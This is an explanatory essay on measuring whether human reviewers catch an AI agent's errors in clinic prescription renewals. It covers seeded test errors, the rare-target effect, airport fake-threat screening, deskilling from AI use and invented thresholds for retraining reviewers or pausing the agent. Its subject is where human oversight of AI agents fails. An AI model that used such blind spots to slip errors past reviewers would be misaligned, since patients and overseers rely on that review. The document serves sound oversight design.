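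Responsibility is hardest to assign when everyone did their job. A pharmacist who catches 27 of the 30 monthly errors in renewals of drugs whose dose depends on kidney function will still miss about 36 a year. Disciplining the pharmacist for each miss would drive away the clinics' best reviewer, and the patients who took the wrong doses would still need treatment and compensation.

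## Testing whether the review catches errors

The example assumes that the clinics' pharmacist catches 27 of 30 errors. A real deployer can see how many cases its reviewers reject, but it can't tell from that number whether the review works.

Suppose reviewers reject 100 of an agent's 10,000 prescription renewals, and every rejection is correct. If the agent got 1% of the renewals wrong, the reviewers caught every error. If it got 4% wrong, they caught only a quarter of the errors, and 300 wrong prescriptions went out. Both cases produce the same 1% rejection rate, because that rate is the error rate multiplied by the detection rate. A falling rejection rate is also ambiguous, since the agent may have improved or the reviewers may have stopped checking.

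### Measures that don't settle it

The number of completed reviews doesn't indicate whether the review catches errors, because the reviewers complete 10,000 in both cases. Their confidence doesn't indicate it either, since the programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* were usually confident when they missed a defect.

Software can record whether a reviewer opened the blood test and for how long, which would expose someone who approves renewals without opening anything. But these records can't establish that a reviewer would catch an error, because people can look straight at one and not recognise it. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 students who searched for a T or an O among similar shapes. In ordinary trials the students missed 32% of the targets, and in over two-fifths of those misses they had looked directly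 at the target. They also cite two earlier studies that used eye tracking to show people which parts of a display they hadn't looked at yet. This feedback didn't make the searches more thorough or reduce the misses of rare targets.

### Planting known errors

A more direct test is to seed errors into the reviewers' normal queue and count how many they catch. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, did this at a breast screening service. Over nine months they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of 14 specialist radiologists. The radiologists missed 15 of the 50 cancers, or 30%.

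Someone with domain expertise has to write the errors. At the clinics, a pharmacist could copy a correct past renewal, remove everything that identifies the patient, and change one thing, such as lowering the latest kidney result. The rest of the record must stay consistent with the change. The pharmacist also writes down what reveals the error. A second pharmacist, who doesn't know the answer, then reads the case to confirm that a person can find the error from the log. Errors that reviewers missed in the past make especially good test cases. Some of Evans's cases were mammograms that a radiologist had passed as normal a year or two before the diagnosis, although the cancer was visible in hindsight.

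The next step is to hide the planted cases. Evans and colleagues gave each one an invented name, birth date and reference number, but kept the true year of birth. They added the cases slowly, so the share of mammograms with cancer rose only from about 0.3% to 1%. No radiologist reported recognising a planted case. Half of the planted cases were normal, so a radiologist who recognised one couldn't have assumed that it showed cancer.

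Finally, the deployer has to keep the seeded errors from taking effect. This is the riskiest part, because a reviewer who misses a seeded error approves it, and the agent could then send a dangerous prescription to a pharmacy. The clinics should use fictional patients and never alter a real patient's record. The engineer should block the command that sends prescriptions for these patients, and test the block by approving each case once before it enters the queue. Evans and colleagues blocked their cases from official reporting, and a radiologist learned that a case was planted only when trying to file a final abnormal report. The clinics could reveal a seeded error when the reviewer puts it on hold, or wait until the case reaches the pharmacist if they also want to test escalation.

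### What 12 out of 20 means

Suppose a pharmacist catches 12 of 20 seeded errors. The best estimate of the detection rate is 60%, but with so few cases, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 39% to 78%. If the pharmacist caught 60 of 100, the interval would narrow to about 50% to 69%. Halving the interval's width takes about four times as many cases.

Even 20 cases can help explain the 1% rejection rate. If reviewers correctly rejected 100 renewals and caught 60% of errors, there were about 167 errors and 67 got through. Across the interval, the number that got through ranges from 28 to 156. Both original explanations, perfect detection and 25% detection, are therefore unlikely. This assumes that the seeded errors are about as hard to spot as the real ones, which the pharmacist who writes them has to judge.

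The score also covers only the logs that the pharmacist reads. If those are the riskiest tenth, it does not measure errors in the other 9,000 renewals.

### Comparing clerks, pharmacists and physicians

To compare reviewers, the clinics should give them the same cases with the same log and time limit, in a different random order for each person. Here are invented results for three people, each given 20 seeded errors of each kind, mixed with correct renewals:

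| Seeded error | Clerk | Pharmacist | Physician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient's record | 16 | 13 | 9 |
| Old dose after kidney function has fallen | 1 | 12 | 9 |
| Drug the patient no longer needs | 2 | 6 | 13 |
| Total out of 60 | 19 | 31 | 31 |

The pharmacist and the physician have the same total but are good at different things, and the clerk is the best at catching mixed-up records. A single score for each person would not have shown these differences.

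When two people judge the same cases, the way to compare them is to count the cases that only one of them caught. Suppose the pharmacist caught five of the outdated doses that the physician missed, and the physician caught two that the pharmacist missed. If they were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen 45% of the time, so the difference between 12 and 9 is weak evidence that the pharmacist is better. But if the pharmacist caught 11 that the clerk missed, and the clerk caught none that the pharmacist missed, a split that uneven would happen only about once in a thousand tests if they were equally good. These results are for one person from each profession, so the clinics would need to test several from each to compare the professions.

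### Missing knowledge or a lapse of attention

A reviewer who misses an outdated dose may not know that it is dangerous, or may have read past it. *Radiological review of prior screening mammograms of screen-detected breast cancer* makes a similar distinction between misperception, when the radiologist doesn't see the lesion, and misinterpretation, when the radiologist sees it but doesn't consider it suspicious. The remedies differ, because a course on kidney drugs won't help a pharmacist who knows them well but is exhausted.

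The simplest check is to show the reviewer the old dose and the new kidney result side by side and ask whether the dose is suitable. A reviewer who answers correctly has the knowledge and probably had a lapse, while one who still approves the dose needs training or shouldn't be checking doses.

Evans and colleagues did something similar on a larger scale. Nine months after the first part of the study, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in a laboratory. All six found the same seven of the 15 cancers that the service had missed, so those misses were probably lapses. The other eight are harder to classify because only some of the six found each one.

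A third method is to show a missed case again later under a new name. A reviewer who misses 40% of errors purely by chance should miss the same error twice only 16% of the time (40% × 40%), or in about three cases out of 20. If the reviewer misses the same eight of the 20 both times, something about those cases is keeping them from seeing the errors. *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target* reports an experiment of this kind. In one type of display, people missed both times in 4.8% of cases, which is consistent with chance. In another type, they did so in 17.8% of cases, too many for chance alone.

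### Rare errors are easier to miss

Evans's radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic but only 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. The main difference was that half of the laboratory cases had cancer, compared with about one in a hundred in the clinic. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, had already found that people become surprisingly inaccurate when targets rarely appear. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets that appear in 10% of images or fewer.

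The laboratory and the clinic also differed in other ways, so rarity may not explain the whole gap. But Evans and colleagues point out that radiologists should have been more motivated in the clinic, where they believed the patients were real. The radiologists also raised somewhat more false alarms in the laboratory (27% against 20%). That difference could be due to chance, but it fits the idea that people who rarely see a real problem need more convincing before they report one.

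People can miss extremely rare targets even more often. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Some kinds of agent error can be that rare too. If one renewal in 200 is wrong, and there are ten kinds of error, a reviewer may see some kinds only once in several thousand logs.

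Reviewers can therefore miss a larger share of an agent's errors when the agent improves. Suppose an update cuts the agent's errors from 200 to 50 a month, and the share that reviewers miss rises from 12% to 30%. Total errors fall by 75%, but missed errors fall by only about 38%, from 24 to 15. The 12% and 30% come from Evans's comparison, in which target frequency differed by much more, so a real update would probably have a smaller effect on reviewers. Reading a log also differs from searching an image, and nobody seems to have measured the rare-target effect in people who review agents.

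The effect also means that a selection test with four faulty runs out of 40 will probably overstate the share of errors candidates would catch on the job, where errors are far rarer. Adding seeded errors to the normal queue gives a better estimate, provided there aren't too many. If the clinics add 20 to the pharmacist's 1,000 kidney-dependent renewals, the share with an error rises from 3% to about 5%.

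Lapses of attention probably contribute to these misses. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) asked 60 people to search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials, and attributed most misses of rare targets to mind wandering. If reviewers miss errors in logs for the same reason, telling them to be more careful won't help much.

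Frequent practice targets may help people find rare ones. In Becker's first experiment, students searched 250 displays, 10% of which contained a target. Mixing in 50 extra displays that all contained a target, each followed by feedback, made the students better at finding the ordinary targets without noticeably increasing false alarms. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies tried earlier. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, but they also increased false alarms.

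However, when students searched for two different targets but the extra displays contained only one of them, they got no better at finding the other. A deployer that seeds only wrong doses may be training its reviewers to look only for wrong doses. The 50 extra displays raised the share with a target from 10% to 25%. To reach 25%, the clinics would have to add almost 3,300 seeded errors to their 10,000 monthly renewals, and reading the seeded errors would take about 109 hours. A warm-up of ten cases, half of them faulty, before each review session would take far less time, though nobody has tested this with logs.

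### What airports learned from fake threats

Airport security has used seeded errors for years. In threat image projection, software adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. The screener is supposed to spot it and then learns that it was fake. Many countries require the system, and airports use the share of fake threats each screener detects to find people who need training.

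An obvious objection is that the fakes look unrealistic. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had 51 screeners rate 600 such images from a European airport. The screeners judged 34% unrealistic, for example because a bomb seemed to pass through another object or a gun lay on top of a small purse, where a terrorist would not leave it. They judged 65% of the images with loose items in a tray unrealistic, compared with 8% of those inside a bag.

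The average hit rate at the airport was 88%, which Riz à Porta and colleagues think probably overstates how well screeners detect real threats. But they cite evidence that screeners who do well on fake threats also do well on a separate certification test. So the hit rate seems more useful for comparing screeners, or for tracking one screener over time, than for estimating how many real bombs they would find. The same caution applies to the clinics' 60%.

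GAO's *Aviation Security* (2016) describes how the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) manages its library of fake threat images. If screeners almost always spot an image, the agency may replace it with a harder one. If they often miss it, the agency checks whether it is unrealistically difficult. The clinics could do the same with their seeded errors.

GAO also found problems that the clinics could repeat. Besides the fake images, TSA staff at each airport ran covert tests in which people carried prohibited items through the checkpoint. When an outside contractor ran the same tests at 40 airports, screeners did worse than in the local tests. TSA officials suspected that the local tests weren't secret enough, because airports had trouble finding testers the screeners wouldn't recognise. The manager who runs the clinics' review therefore shouldn't also run the test. Someone also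 has to collect the results. In fiscal year 2013, nearly 14% of airports sent headquarters no data on fake threats.

A good hit rate also doesn't prove that the whole checkpoint works. Good Morning America reports that undercover teams once got weapons or explosive materials past the TSA in 95% of attempts. That figure and the 88% hit rate can both be true because they measure different things. GAO notes that in the government's covert tests of spring 2015, the testers hid the items on their bodies, where someone reading X-ray images of bags couldn't have seen them.

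Another objection to seeded errors is that they damage trust. Reviewers may feel that their employer is trying to trap them, or resent spending time on patients who don't exist. They may also look for signs that a case is fake instead of reading the log, or dismiss a real emergency as another test.

The clinics can tell reviewers that seeded errors exist, how many to expect and what happens to the results, without revealing which cases are planted. The radiologists in Evans's study had agreed in writing to take part, and still none reported recognising a planted case. The clinics should also let reviewers challenge a case they consider unfair, and require everyone to treat each case as real until the screen shows that it was planted. Feedback from reviewers can help improve the test too. After screeners complained that the TSA's annual test made them anxious, the agency added practice attempts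 and spread the test over the year. Pass rates rose, though the reason could be easier conditions or better screening.

### Whether reviewers lose their skill

A reviewer who passes a test in January may do worse by December. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that, in late 2021, introduced an AI system for spotting growths. After that, the date of the examination determined whether the system was on or off.

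The researchers compared only examinations done without AI, from about three months before AI was introduced and three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before the introduction and 22.4% of 648 after it. The difference of 6 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

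This was a before-and-after comparison without a control group, so the AI system may not be the cause. The number of examinations nearly doubled, from 795 to 1,382 including those with AI, partly because Poland suspended its screening programme and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), suggests that the heavier workload could explain the drop. The patients or working conditions may also have changed, since AI usually raises detection, yet in the later months the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations with AI, also below the earlier rate of 28.4% without it. The number of advanced adenomas per examination stayed practically the same.

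*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), a newer study, found no such loss. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before they used AI and 27.2% after they stopped. The study was too small to rule out a decline, since its margin of error includes a fall to about 23%. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. Any loss of skill might therefore fade once doctors stop using AI.

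Research on reliance comes closer to the reviewer's job, which is to notice when the AI system is wrong. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026), an opinion article, summarizes Spatola's own experiments. People relied more over time on systems that gave direct answers than on systems that helped them think a problem through. When the system later gave wrong advice, those who had come to rely on it were worse at spotting even obvious errors. The article gives no figures, so the size of the effect is unclear, but the finding supports Spatola's advice to test users after repeated exposure as well as at the start.

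Practice without the agent is a plausible remedy. The TSA requires screeners who go 15 days in a row without performing a task to retrain before they do it alone again. The clinics' pharmacist could decide ten renewals a week from the patients' records before seeing what the agent did. This would maintain the pharmacist's skill at judging doses, and any disagreement may reveal an error by the agent that nobody had thought to seed.

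No one knows how much practice is enough. The Polish doctors did 47% of their later examinations without AI, and their detection rate still fell. If the AI system did cause the drop, occasional practice may not prevent it. The clinics should therefore keep measuring with seeded errors rather than assume practice has solved the problem.

### When to retrain, replace, narrow or stop

Airport screeners face consequences for failing tests. Under EU rules, a screener whose hit rate on fake threats is too low has to retrain and pass an image test before going back to work. The TSA requires training for anyone who misses its monthly target, which it keeps secret. A screener who fails a covert test must stop that duty immediately and retrain before resuming it. Someone who repeatedly fails part of the annual test can lose their job.

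A deployer can work out its own threshold from the number of missed errors it can accept. If *E* errors a month reach the reviewer and at most *M* may get through, the detection rate *s* has to satisfy

*s* ≥ 1 − *M* / *E*

The pharmacist's kidney-dependent renewals contain about 30 errors a month. If the clinics can accept six missed errors a month, the pharmacist has to catch at least 80%. For an error that could kill someone, the acceptable number may be close to zero. No human reviewer will meet that standard alone, so that error needs an automatic block.

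The clinics also have to allow for luck. A pharmacist who catches 80% of errors on average will catch 12 or fewer out of 20 only about 3% of the time, so a score that low is a reasonable warning. But a pharmacist who catches 60% on average will still score above 12 in about 42% of months. Three months of results are much more reliable. If a score of 41 or fewer out of 60 counts as failing, the weaker pharmacist would fail more than nine times in ten, and the stronger one about one time in fifty.

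The clinics might use these rules, which are invented:

| Result | Response |
|---|---|
| A pharmacist catches 12 or fewer of 20 seeded errors in a month | A second pharmacist rereads the first one's recent approvals, and the clinics find out whether knowledge or attention failed |
| A pharmacist catches 41 or fewer of 60 in three months | Retrain the pharmacist, who must pass a new test before reviewing these renewals alone |
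| The same pharmacist fails again after retraining | Replace that person for this kind of renewal |
| Several qualified reviewers miss the same kind of error | Narrow the agent's permissions, so that it sets these cases aside |
| More than six errors a month still get through, by the clinics' estimate | Stop the agent from renewing kidney-dependent drugs |
| A missed error seriously harms a patient | Stop all renewals of that type until the clinics know the cause |

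False alarms need a limit too. If a pharmacist rejects more than, say, 10% of the correct planted cases, the clinics should find out why.

Pausing the agent should require less evidence than replacing a reviewer. A pause creates some extra work for the clinics, but they can end it the next day if the bad score was due to chance. Reinstating a pharmacist who lost a job over 20 unlucky cases is harder.
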